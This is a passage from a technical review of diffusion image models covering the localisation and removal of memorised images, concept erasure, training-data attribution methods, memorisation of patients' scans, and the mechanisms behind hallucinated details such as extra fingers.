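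Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found a different location when they examined the feed-forward layers (MLPs) in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*. They used Wanda, a pruning method originally developed for language models, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the input it receives. A weight of 0.5 with an input of 4 scores 2, so it outranks a weight of 1 with an input of 1. They set a weight to zero if its score was in the top 1 per cent for memorised prompts and higher than its score for an empty prompt.

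Chavhan and colleagues found very similar sets of weights for different groups of ten memorised prompts, and took this as evidence that memorised images share one compact region of the network. They also added 50 duplicates of each of 100 randomly chosen pictures to Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result. The model memorised eight of the duplicated pictures. After pruning, a standard extraction test found no memorised pictures.

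These two studies seemed to provide strong evidence for localisation. In each, a small, targeted change nearly stopped the copying, and the model still worked. But both relied on prompts to check whether the images were gone. Hintersdorf and colleagues also noted that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, and that other parts of the U-Net then carry it out.

### The images remained in the model

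Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), a team that included all five developers of NeMo, tested in *Finding Dori* whether pruning had deleted the images. They pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method and tried to reproduce the training images, first with the original prompts and then with other inputs. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures scored above 0.7 for similarity to it.

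| Model and images | Share reproduced, original prompts | Share reproduced, other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, no pruning | 0.98 | not reported |
| Memorised images, after NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Memorised images, after Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Images never memorised | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wanda appeared to have solved the problem completely when the model was tested with the original prompts, but other inputs still made the model reproduce nearly three-quarters of the images. The last row gives the result for control images that the model had not memorised. This control is essential because a sufficiently forceful input can make a model produce almost any picture. The same procedure did not reproduce the control images (one passage of the paper gives a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.00), so the copies of the memorised images must have come from information that remained in the weights.

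Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave similar results. With the original prompts, the share of images reproduced was 0.06 after NeMo and 0.00 after Wanda. With other inputs, the shares were 1.00 and 0.53. Repeating NeMo to remove more neurons still left the images recoverable. Removing 10 per cent of the weights with Wanda eliminated them but badly damaged the model's ability to generate anything else.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for signs of locality in the inputs, the activations and the weights, and found none:

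- They collected 100 inputs that all reproduced the same memorised image. These were scattered throughout the space of text embeddings, and were further apart than the embeddings of ordinary prompts.
- The 100 inputs produced very different activations at the first denoising step. In the layers that NeMo examines, the activations differed about as much as they did between prompts for 100 different memorised images. In the layers that Wanda examines, they differed slightly less.
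- The pruning methods chose different weights depending on which input they were given, even though the image was the same. For Wanda, the overlap between two choices was below 0.6 in most layers, where 1 means identical sets.

NeMo's overlap looked better, at above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where NeMo found most of its neurons and the overlap was about 0.6. However, NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the researchers scored two empty selections as perfect agreement.

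For both methods, agreement between two inputs for the same image was about the same as agreement between prompts for two different images. Another explanation for the shared region that Chavhan and colleagues reported may therefore be that its weights have a general role in turning certain prompts into copies, without storing the copies themselves.

The comparisons of inputs and activations used many inputs but only one memorised image, so they don't show how much memorised images differ from one another. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an old model. Researchers keep using it because it is the only model with a large public list of memorised prompts, and later models memorise less because their developers removed duplicates from the training data.

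NeMo's original experiment correctly showed that switching off the neurons stops the copying when the model receives the original prompt. The mistake was to conclude that the model stored the image in those neurons, when they were a route to it. This matters less for a service that accepts only typed prompts, because Kowalczuk and colleagues supplied their inputs directly to the network as embeddings, and users of such a service cannot. Anyone who downloads the weights can, so pruning is not a safe way to prepare a model for public release.

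### Repairing the whole model

If many parts of the network can contribute to a copy, a repair may have to change all of them. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the model. They trained it to make varied pictures with similar content from many of the inputs that had produced a copy. They also trained it on ordinary pairs of images and captions so that it would keep its general abilities.

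After five passes through the training data, the model could still reproduce 2% of the memorised images, which was a single image that had appeared many times in the original training data. Image quality did not suffer, and FID improved slightly from 14.44 to 13.61. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the same repair reduced the share to 6%. Training a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model did not work.

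The repair is much more reliable than pruning, though it has mostly been tested on the kind of input it was designed to resist. Pruning only suppresses copying, but it still helped to create a repair that removes copying, because the researchers used pruned models to make the replacement pictures for the training data.

They also tested SISS, an existing method for making a model forget a particular image, which left 39 per cent of the memorised images recoverable. Two methods for removing whole concepts left 97 and 98 per cent recoverable. This is less surprising, because they are meant to remove a concept such as "car" entirely, not to delete one memorised photograph of a car while leaving the model able to draw others.

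### Removing a concept

Some concept-removal methods target features instead of layers or neurons. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion, one for objects and one for styles. The method scores each feature by its share of the total activation on prompts that contain the concept, minus its share on prompts that don't. While the model generates a picture, SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active. In a separate test, an average of fewer than two features per object was enough to identify most of the objects.

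When SAeUron removed a style on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, a classifier failed to recognise that style in 96.76 per cent of pictures. It still recognised the other styles 98.70 per cent of the time and the objects 98.10 per cent of the time. SAeUron was less effective on objects, with a removal rate of 84.23 per cent, and the classifier recognised the styles in only 76.78 per cent of the remaining tests. SalUn, which changes the model's weights, did better on objects overall, averaging 94.28 per cent across the three measures compared with 83.69 for SAeUron.

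SAeUron lets a developer inspect the features before blocking them. But it depends on the quality of the autoencoder and works less well on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data. One concept can also be spread over several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) addresses this by using labels during training to tie each concept more closely to a feature.

SAeUron suppresses a concept but leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so anyone running the model locally can restore the concept by removing the autoencoder. *Concept Acupuncturist*, a 2026 successor, changes the weights themselves. It finds the block whose features are most closely associated with the concept and uses an autoencoder to calculate what the block's output would be with those features suppressed. It then fine-tunes the block to produce that output without the autoencoder.

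The table shows how often a classifier failed to find the concept in pictures that SDXL Turbo made in one step from prompts asking for that concept.

| Concept | Unedited model | SAeUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.44% | 13.82% | 94.16% |
| Van Gogh's style | 57.68% | 76.90% | 95.92% |
| Church | 1.60% | 50.00% | 84.40% |
| Parachute | 1.60% | 34.00% | 45.60% |

The new method averaged 80.02 per cent and SAeUron 43.68 per cent. The Van Gogh figures are less impressive than they look, because the classifier missed the style in more than half of the unedited model's pictures. Parachutes were difficult for both methods, probably because their representation is spread over more features. Suppressing one feature could remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features left the church in the picture.

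A method can also have a high removal rate and still damage the images. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron had a slightly higher average removal rate than its successor (97.40 per cent compared with 95.40), but much worse image quality, with an FID of 266.78 compared with 82.29 (lower is better). The successor also removed more than intended in some cases. When it was used to remove nudity, it sometimes removed the whole person.

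### Knowledge destroyed and knowledge avoided

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, as the pruning experiments showed. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a removal method might work. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept under any conditions. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it.

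Testing with ordinary prompts can't show whether a removal method has erased a concept or only made it harder to reach. Lu and colleagues applied seven removal methods to ten objects and three artistic styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the removed concept in less than 5 per cent of pictures for every method. Removed concepts can still return, for example when someone later fine-tunes the model on unrelated material, as *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports.

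The pictures a model draws in place of a removed concept can suggest whether the method destroyed the concept or only disrupted the guidance towards it. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the removal and tracked how the pictures changed. If a method destroys the concept but leaves the guidance intact, the prompt should still steer the model towards the same region, where it settles on a similar subject that it can still draw. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, often produced a consistent replacement, as this predicts. If a method only disrupts the guidance, the pictures should resemble what the model draws without a prompt. Two versions of a method called ESD behaved more like this, producing varied pictures. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a method that only disrupts the guidance can also happen to produce a consistent replacement.

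More thorough removal usually did more harm to other concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2 per cent of pictures after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0 per cent after UCE, which mainly redirects the prompt. Some methods didn't fit clearly into either category and seemed thorough in one test but not another, so Lu and colleagues recommend several kinds of test.

It is also unclear how far a removal should extend. If a developer removes Van Gogh's style, the model might reasonably keep Edvard Munch's related style or lose it too. Current methods can't control this precisely, and those that destroy knowledge are more likely to affect both styles.

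## Which training images does an output come from?

A memorised picture comes from one training image, but text-to-image models usually produce images distinct from any training image, as *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) points out. Data attribution looks for the training images behind any output, copied or not. It aims to determine how the output would change if a particular image had been left out of training.

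### Estimating the effect of one image

The direct answer is a subtraction:

Δ_i = V(x; θ_−i) − V(x; θ)

Here V measures the model's behaviour on the output x and is usually the denoising loss on x. The existing model has weights θ, and retraining it without image i gives weights θ_−i. If the loss is higher after retraining, the model has become worse at producing x, so image i had helped it produce x.

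Doing this for every image in a collection of 400 million would take 400 million training runs. Two runs on the same data can also produce different models if they start from different random weights, and that variation could hide the effect of one image.

Influence functions avoid retraining. They work out how the weights would shift if image i counted slightly less in the training loss, then extrapolate to removing it completely. In the form that Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) give in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, the estimate is

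Δ_i ≈ (1/N)·∇V(θ)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇ℓ_i(θ)

- N is the number of training images.
- ∇ℓ_i(θ) is the gradient of the loss on image i, which records how that loss responds to a small change in each weight.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the gradient into an estimated shift in the weights.
- ∇V(θ) is the gradient of V, which turns the shift in the weights into a change in V. The ᵀ makes the product a single number.

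Suppose a model has one weight θ, its training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is (θ − example)². Training sets θ to the average, 3. The estimated shift in θ from removing the 6 is that example's gradient, 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, divided by the second derivative of the loss, H = 2, and by the number of examples, N = 3, which gives −1. The true shift is −1.5, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate has the correct sign but is too small, and the error shrinks as the training set grows.

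The main obstacle is H. Even the small model that Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained on 32 × 32 pictures for *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* has 35.7 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than a thousand trillion entries. TRAK, a method originally developed for classifiers, shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which is what the formula needs. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) writes TRAK's score as

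τ_i = φ(x)ᵀ·(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹·φ(x_i)·r_i

where φ(x) and φ(x_i) are the shrunken gradients for the output and the training image, and Φ stacks the shrunken gradients of all the training images. If each has 4,096 numbers, ΦᵀΦ is a manageable 4,096 × 4,096 replacement for the Hessian. The last factor, r_i, is a weight for each training image, which the diffusion version leaves out.

### The linear datamodeling score

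Researchers test these estimates by retraining the model on random subsets of the data, each typically half of the full set. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its images to predict how well the retrained model will fit the output. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual results, so it compares only their rank order.

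Suppose a method gives four training images, A, B, C and D, scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the researchers retrain on four pairs:

| Subset | Total score | Predicted rank | Actual loss on the output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.14 | 3 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 2 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. With M = 4 subsets, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or an LDS of 80 per cent. Real methods score far lower. The test also takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues used 64 subsets and trained three models on each to average out the randomness of training.

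### A less justified measure scores better

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) applied TRAK to a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small photographs. They got a higher LDS on generated pictures with gradients of ‖ε_θ‖², the squared size of the noise estimate, than with gradients of the training loss, ‖ε − ε_θ‖² (23.94 per cent against 15.46). The training loss had been the natural choice because the model had learned by minimising it and the test measured changes in it, whereas ‖ε_θ‖² ignores whether the estimate is correct. The gap was wider when they averaged over only 10 noise levels instead of 1,000 (16.20 per cent against 5.14).

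Zheng and colleagues called the new method D-TRAK and could not explain why it worked better. One later argument is that the loss is a poor guide to what a model generates. For example, if the true noise is 0.4, estimates of 0.3 and 0.5 give the same loss but lead to different pictures. That is a good reason to measure something other than the loss, but it doesn't explain why D-TRAK worked better, because D-TRAK was better at predicting the loss itself.

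Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the loss and instead improved the approximation of the Hessian, calculating it layer by layer. Their method predicted changes in the loss better than both TRAK and D-TRAK. It was good at finding important images but poor at predicting the size of their effect. It often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on an output, whereas removals mostly raised it. They also found that with enough training data, the probability of a generated image stayed almost constant whichever half of the data they removed. For a model trained on a very large collection, removing any single image may often make little difference to an output.

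### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues showed how well a method can do without looking at the model. Their method, NDA, adds noise to the generated picture, cuts it into patches, and gives each training patch u a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ·u‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

where x_t is the noisy patch. Closely matching patches get most of the weight. The formula comes from the mathematics of an ideal denoiser that works patch by patch. The table gives LDS percentages for generated pictures. CelebA is a collection of faces, and CLIP similarity simply ranks training images by how much they resemble the output.

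| Method | Uses the generative model | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | No | 4.01 | 1.69 | 3.03 |
| TRAK | Yes | 5.78 | 2.20 | 7.02 |
| NDA | No | 15.91 | 7.41 | 13.92 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 18.82 | 11.05 | 16.84 |

NDA assigns a given image the same attributions for every model trained on the same data, so it can't be used to explain how two such models differ. Its success suggests that much of what attribution methods detect is a relationship between the image and the training data.

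The newest studies test a method more directly by removing the images it ranks highest, retraining the model, and generating again from the same starting noise. This works because removing random training images barely changes what a diffusion model generates. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, removed 40 per cent of the training data at random and got almost the same pictures. If removing the highest-ranked images changes the picture much more than random removal does, the method has found influential images.

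Their own method, MUCS, fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the copy has become worse at denoising. TID, a method from *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026), instead estimates how much removing a training image would change the model's output on noisy versions of the generated picture. A faster version, TIDE (unrelated to the sparse autoencoder method of the same name), uses a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's activations. It takes milliseconds per picture.

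Liu and colleagues compared these methods on three datasets, removing the top 2 per cent of training images for each output. A score of 0.5 means the removals changed the pictures no more than random removals did, and 1 means the two were always distinguishable. DAS is the method from *Diffusion Attribution Score*.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
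|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Theory was again an unreliable guide to which choices matter in practice. The exact derivation of TID includes two correction terms that the method leaves out, but restoring them changed its CIFAR-10 score by only 0.3 per cent. Using different noise for the output and the training images lowered the score by 9.2 per cent.

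A single score per image also does not show what the image contributed. For a watercolour of a dog, one training image may have supplied the dog and another the style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, separate the two by running the model on the same noisy picture under two conditions that differ in one property, and recording how the activations differ over the denoising steps. They tested this by generating red triangles with a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. When they looked for the training images behind the shape or the colour, about 93 per cent of the top ten had the right one. This test checks whether the images share the property, which is weaker evidence than removing them and retraining the model would give.

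### Large text-to-image models

The scores above come from small models. Serrà and colleagues used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels and acknowledged that their datasets are far from those used to train current large models.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) came closest to a realistic scale in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 400 million images of LAION-400M. They started from AbU+, a slow method that, like MUCS, makes the model forget the output. On a smaller model, AbU+ took 2.28 hours to rank about 100,000 images for one output, and at that rate ranking all of LAION-400M would take about a year. They therefore trained a fast network to imitate AbU+, using only the 100,000 images closest to each output.

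Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so the tests on it could show only whether the fast network agreed with AbU+, not whether either was right. This matters because the evidence on the underlying approach conflicts. In retraining tests on the smaller model, removing the images AbU+ selected raised the loss on an output more than removing those selected by the other methods. But when Serrà and colleagues reimplemented its predecessor, AbU, it scored between 0.51 and 0.55, close to chance. They had tuned it on CIFAR-10, which may have put it at a disadvantage on other datasets. On Stable Diffusion, the fast network needed captions to imitate AbU+ well, which suggests that AbU+ favours images with similar captions.

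### Influence, resemblance and copying

A training image influences an output if leaving it out of training would change the output. It resembles the output if the two look alike. The output is a copy if it reproduces the image closely enough that chance or a shared subject can't explain the match.

A training image can resemble an output without having much influence on it. If a training set contains a thousand similar photographs of the Eiffel Tower, all of them may resemble a generated tower, but leaving out any one would change almost nothing. Even a photograph that the output plainly copies can have a low influence score. If it appears twice in the training set, the model may still be able to reproduce it after one of the duplicates is removed, so each duplicate scores low. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

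Dividing payments between artists would also be difficult because an artist's share could depend mainly on which attribution method the company chose. Serrà and colleagues compared the top-ranked training images from different methods and found that almost no two methods shared more than 35 per cent of them.

### Copies of patients' scans

Hospitals often can't share scans, so some researchers train a generative model on them and share synthetic scans instead. This protects patients only if the synthetic scans aren't copies of real ones. An early study, *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* by Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), found that models had memorised heart and knee scans from their training data.

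Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) followed it with a larger study, *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. They trained latent diffusion models on four datasets and generated as many scans as each training set contained. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different model.

| Scans | Number used for training | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
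|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 43.8%, 40.5% | 91.7%, 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2%, 48.2% | 76.1%, 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8%, 30.8% | 37.3%, 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, the models memorised 37.2 per cent of the training scans, and 68.7 per cent of the synthetic scans were copies. To find the copies, the researchers trained a separate network to place a scan close to flipped, rotated or slightly altered versions of itself and far from other scans. They measured the distance from each training scan to its nearest synthetic scan, and compared it with the distances from training scans to real scans that were not in the generative model's training data. A synthetic scan counted as a copy if it was closer to a training scan than 95 per cent of those real scans were.

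When checked against a person's judgement of 100 pairs, this procedure caught between 81 and 100 per cent of copies and correctly cleared between 86 and 95 per cent of new scans. It produces more false alarms as the number of synthetic scans grows. With 10,000 synthetic X-rays, it flagged 32.6 per cent of the X-rays used in training and wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of those not used. Two experts graded 50 of the flagged X-rays. Each rejected six and classed most of the rest as copies with small differences, such as missing vessels.

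Randomly flipping and rotating the X-rays during training reduced the share memorised from 32.6 to 5.6 per cent. Enlarging the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays, with the same number of passes through the data, also reduced the share, but the number memorised rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

Other work suggests that the risk varies with the type of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain scans, people judged 90 per cent of generated CT scans to be replicas, but only 10 per cent of MR angiograms, which show blood vessels. Comparing whole images worked well for detecting replicas among the CT scans, while comparing vessel outlines worked better for the angiograms. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* calls the field's criteria for memorisation "subjective and non-standardised". It also found that synthetic tumours resembled training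 examples more closely than synthetic healthy anatomy did, probably because each tumour has an unusual shape and position. Patients with rare conditions may therefore be the most likely to have their scans reproduced.

### Practical uses

Attribution is most useful for tracing a recurring fault. If a model keeps drawing hands with six fingers, a developer could rank the training images by their estimated influence on several bad examples and inspect the top few hundred for mislabelled or distorted pictures. The ranking only has to produce a good shortlist, and the removal tests show that it can for small models. Retraining or fine-tuning without the suspect images would then show whether they caused the fault.

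A developer who holds the training set can partly check consent by searching the set for an artist's work, which requires no attribution method. Attribution is needed only to estimate whether that work affected a particular output, and no one has yet confirmed such estimates for large models by retraining.

Copy detection is the direct tool for finding leaked training images, and a hospital can run it on synthetic scans before releasing them. This screening protects the released scans but not a released model, because anyone who has the weights can generate more scans, which may also copy training images. Pruning the model before release does not reliably prevent such copying.

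## Why do image models produce impossible details, and can the cause be detected from inside?

Searching the training data can explain a fault only if the training pictures contain it. Image models also produce details that none of their training pictures show, such as a sixth finger on a hand. The cause of these faults must lie at least partly in how the network generalises from its data. Researchers have worked out a mechanism for a few of them.

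### Switching off the units behind visible artefacts

An early success came from *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied GAN generators trained on photographs of churches and rooms. The researchers treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a unit, with one activation at every location. For each of the 512 units in one layer, they looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most, and noted the units whose pictures had obvious artefacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes.

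Setting those 20 units to zero removed the artefacts. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random units. The team measured FID on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain would be smaller for typical pictures.

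They also tried to automate the search. For each unit, they took the 10,000 of 200,000 pictures that activated it most and calculated the FID of that group. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had picked. Choosing at random would find fewer than one on average, so the score is useful, but it missed the other 10.

The same kind of intervention worked less consistently on objects. Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller. Switching on "door" units added a door of a suitable size and style to a building, but did not add one to the sky. Later layers can evidently override a unit, so its effect depends on the rest of the picture.

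Switching off a unit may suppress a fault without removing its source, as happened with memorised pictures. This matters less for artefacts, because nobody is trying to bring them back. The experiment doesn't explain why training produced faulty units, but a developer can make the repair without knowing the reason.

### Objects that a GAN leaves out

Some faults cannot be seen in any single picture. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to label every pixel of 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones with one of 336 object classes. They compared the average area each class covered in the two sets. A GAN trained on pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, lamps and several types of furniture.

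The team tried to reproduce individual photographs to see what happened to these objects. Reproducing a photograph with the whole generator is very difficult, so they searched for activations partway through the network from which the later layers could rebuild it. The later layers can make any picture the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce a fence, the generator cannot either. The search is approximate, so one failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than the statistics.

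The reconstructions showed plausible scenes with the objects left out, rather than distorted or blurred. Bau and colleagues give examples in which people, vehicles, signs and monuments are missing. A check for artefacts would not catch these omissions. Finding them requires comparing the distribution of each object class across many generated pictures with its distribution in real ones.

### Samples between separated groups of data

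Diffusion models can also add things that their training data excludes. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) call a sample a hallucination if it has practically no chance of occurring in the real data distribution. This definition depends only on the training distribution, so it would also cover a rare but real hand with six fingers if the data excluded such hands.

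The simplest example from Aithal and colleagues uses single numbers instead of pictures. The training data comes equally from three narrow groups, or modes, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They count a sample as a hallucination if it is more than about six standard deviations from every centre, which includes anything between 1.3 and 1.7.

Consider an ideal denoiser near the end of generation, when the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.087. Ignoring the slight shrinking of the signal, each noisy group has a variance v of 0.05² + 0.087², or about 0.01. For a noisy value x between the first two groups, the odds that it came from the group at 2 instead of the group at 1 are

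odds = exp((2x − 3) / (2v))

At x = 1.45, the odds are about 1 to 148, and the ideal estimate of the clean number is 1.12. At x = 1.55, the odds are about 148 to 1, and the estimate is 1.88. A change of 0.1 in the input moves the estimate by 0.76. As the noise disappears, this jump approaches a vertical step.

Neural networks tend to learn a smoother curve than the ideal denoiser's. Suppose the network's estimate at x = 1.45 is 1.4 instead of 1.12. Denoising then leaves the sample near 1.4, between the groups, whereas the ideal denoiser would have moved it towards 1. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation.

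They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers and drew 100 million samples from it, some of which fell between the groups. When they replaced the network's estimates with the exact ones, no samples fell between the groups. This tests the cause directly, but it is possible only because the exact answer is available for such simple data. More training data or more denoising steps reduced the number of stray samples. Moving the third group from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between it and its neighbour. With 25 groups in a two-dimensional grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

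The evidence for pictures is less direct. In one experiment, each training image had three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated images did. A picture with two squares isn't a blend of the pixels of two training images, so Aithal and colleagues suggest that the interpolation happens in the network's activations. They base this on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the U-Net's bottleneck, in which pictures with two squares lie between pictures with a square at the top and pictures with a square at the bottom. However, t-SNE plots can distort distances, and the team did not test their explanation by changing the activations.

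They also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It still produced hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight fingers. This weakens the common explanations that hands in training pictures are too small or partly hidden. Mode interpolation remains a hypothesis for hands, because nobody can calculate the exact denoiser for all possible photographs of hands and substitute it for the network.

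### Detecting an estimate that won't settle

If a sample lies where the network's estimate changes steeply, small movements during denoising should keep changing the estimate. Aithal and colleagues turned this idea into a detector. At each step between T₁ and T₂, they record the predicted clean image x̂_0, then calculate how much the predictions vary around their mean:

Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|)·Σ (x̂_0 at step t − mean of x̂_0)²

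Suppose four successive predictions for a number are 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. Their population variance is 0.00005. If the predictions are 1.2, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.8, it is 0.05, a thousand times as large. The detector rejects samples whose variance is above a chosen threshold. It can also work on a finished sample by adding noise again and recording the predictions at several noise levels.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Acceptable samples kept |
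|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three groups | 95% | 98% |
| Points in a grid of 25 groups | 96% | 95% |
| Triangles, squares and pentagons | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

The detector's practical value depends on how common the fault is. If 50 of 1,000 shape pictures contain a repeated shape, the detector removes about 48 of them, but it discards about 48 of the 950 good ones too. The share of faulty pictures falls from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The hands test used 88 generated pictures with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few. Removing 80 per cent of the faulty pictures leaves 8 of them and about 71 good ones, so about one in ten of the remaining hands is wrong.

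The steps at which to measure also need adjusting for each model. The team measured the last 15 steps for the single numbers. They used steps 850 to 700 of 1,000 for the shapes, counting down from pure noise, because the pictures had largely settled by then. A developer would need labelled failures from a new model to choose the steps and the threshold.

One use of the detector is to protect models that learn from generated data. When the researchers repeatedly trained a new model on the previous one's output, stray samples built up, and after 20 rounds the 25 groups had nearly merged into one. Filtering each round's output with the detector slowed this decline more than discarding samples at random did.

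### Mosaics of local patches

Another explanation starts from the training loss, which has an exact best solution when the training set is finite. That solution is a weighted average of the training images, with weights given by the same formula as in the attribution method NDA, but applied to whole images instead of patches. When little noise remains, almost all the weight goes to the closest training image. A model that minimised the loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images, so anything new that a diffusion model makes, good or bad, depends on its falling short of that solution.

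Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose that convolutional networks fall short in two ways. One is locality, meaning the network estimates each pixel only from a patch around it. The other is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input simply shifts the output, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these constraints. It uses the same kind of weighted average, but calculates it separately for each pixel by comparing the surrounding patch with patches from anywhere in any training image.

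At the end of denoising, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the area around that pixel. The result is a mosaic in which every small area looks right, though the whole image may not resemble any training picture.

Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images, while the local denoiser can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel matches the majority of its 3 × 3 patch. For example, it can produce a picture that is half black and half white, because a black pixel on the border has six black pixels in its patch and three white ones. It can't produce a single black pixel on a white background, because the other eight pixels in that patch are white. The number of permitted pictures grows exponentially with the size of the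 image.

In trained networks, the patch is large at the start of denoising and shrinks as the noise disappears, to less than about five pixels wide late in the process. One side of a garment can then become a sleeve or a trouser leg without any information about how many the garment already has. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the theory produced the same faults from the same starting noise.

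The theory also predicts images that have no faults. Kamb and Ganguli measured how well its predictions matched the networks' images using r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the theory accounts for. For the best network on each of four datasets, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a generative model because the predictions match individual images, not just averages. However, the theory takes one quantity, the patch size at each step, from the trained network.

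These networks were small, worked on images of about 32 × 32 pixels or less and had no self-attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For a U-Net with self-attention, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for an ideal denoiser that only memorises. Where the theory predicted a mosaic, the network with attention often produced a more coherent object, with a clearer outline and a smoother background. Most current image models rely heavily on attention, so the theory may explain only part of their mistakes.

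Mode interpolation and patch mosaics could both produce an extra finger, but they might leave different signs. If every patch in a mosaic closely matches the training data, the model's predictions could settle early, and a detector that looks for unstable predictions would miss the error. Applying the detector to the three-legged trousers that the patch theory predicts could test this.

### Does locality come from the network or the data?

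Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional design. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, pointing out that transformers also produce new images without built-in locality and that a U-Net can generally draw on the whole picture. They argue that the network learns which pixels are useful for predicting one another.

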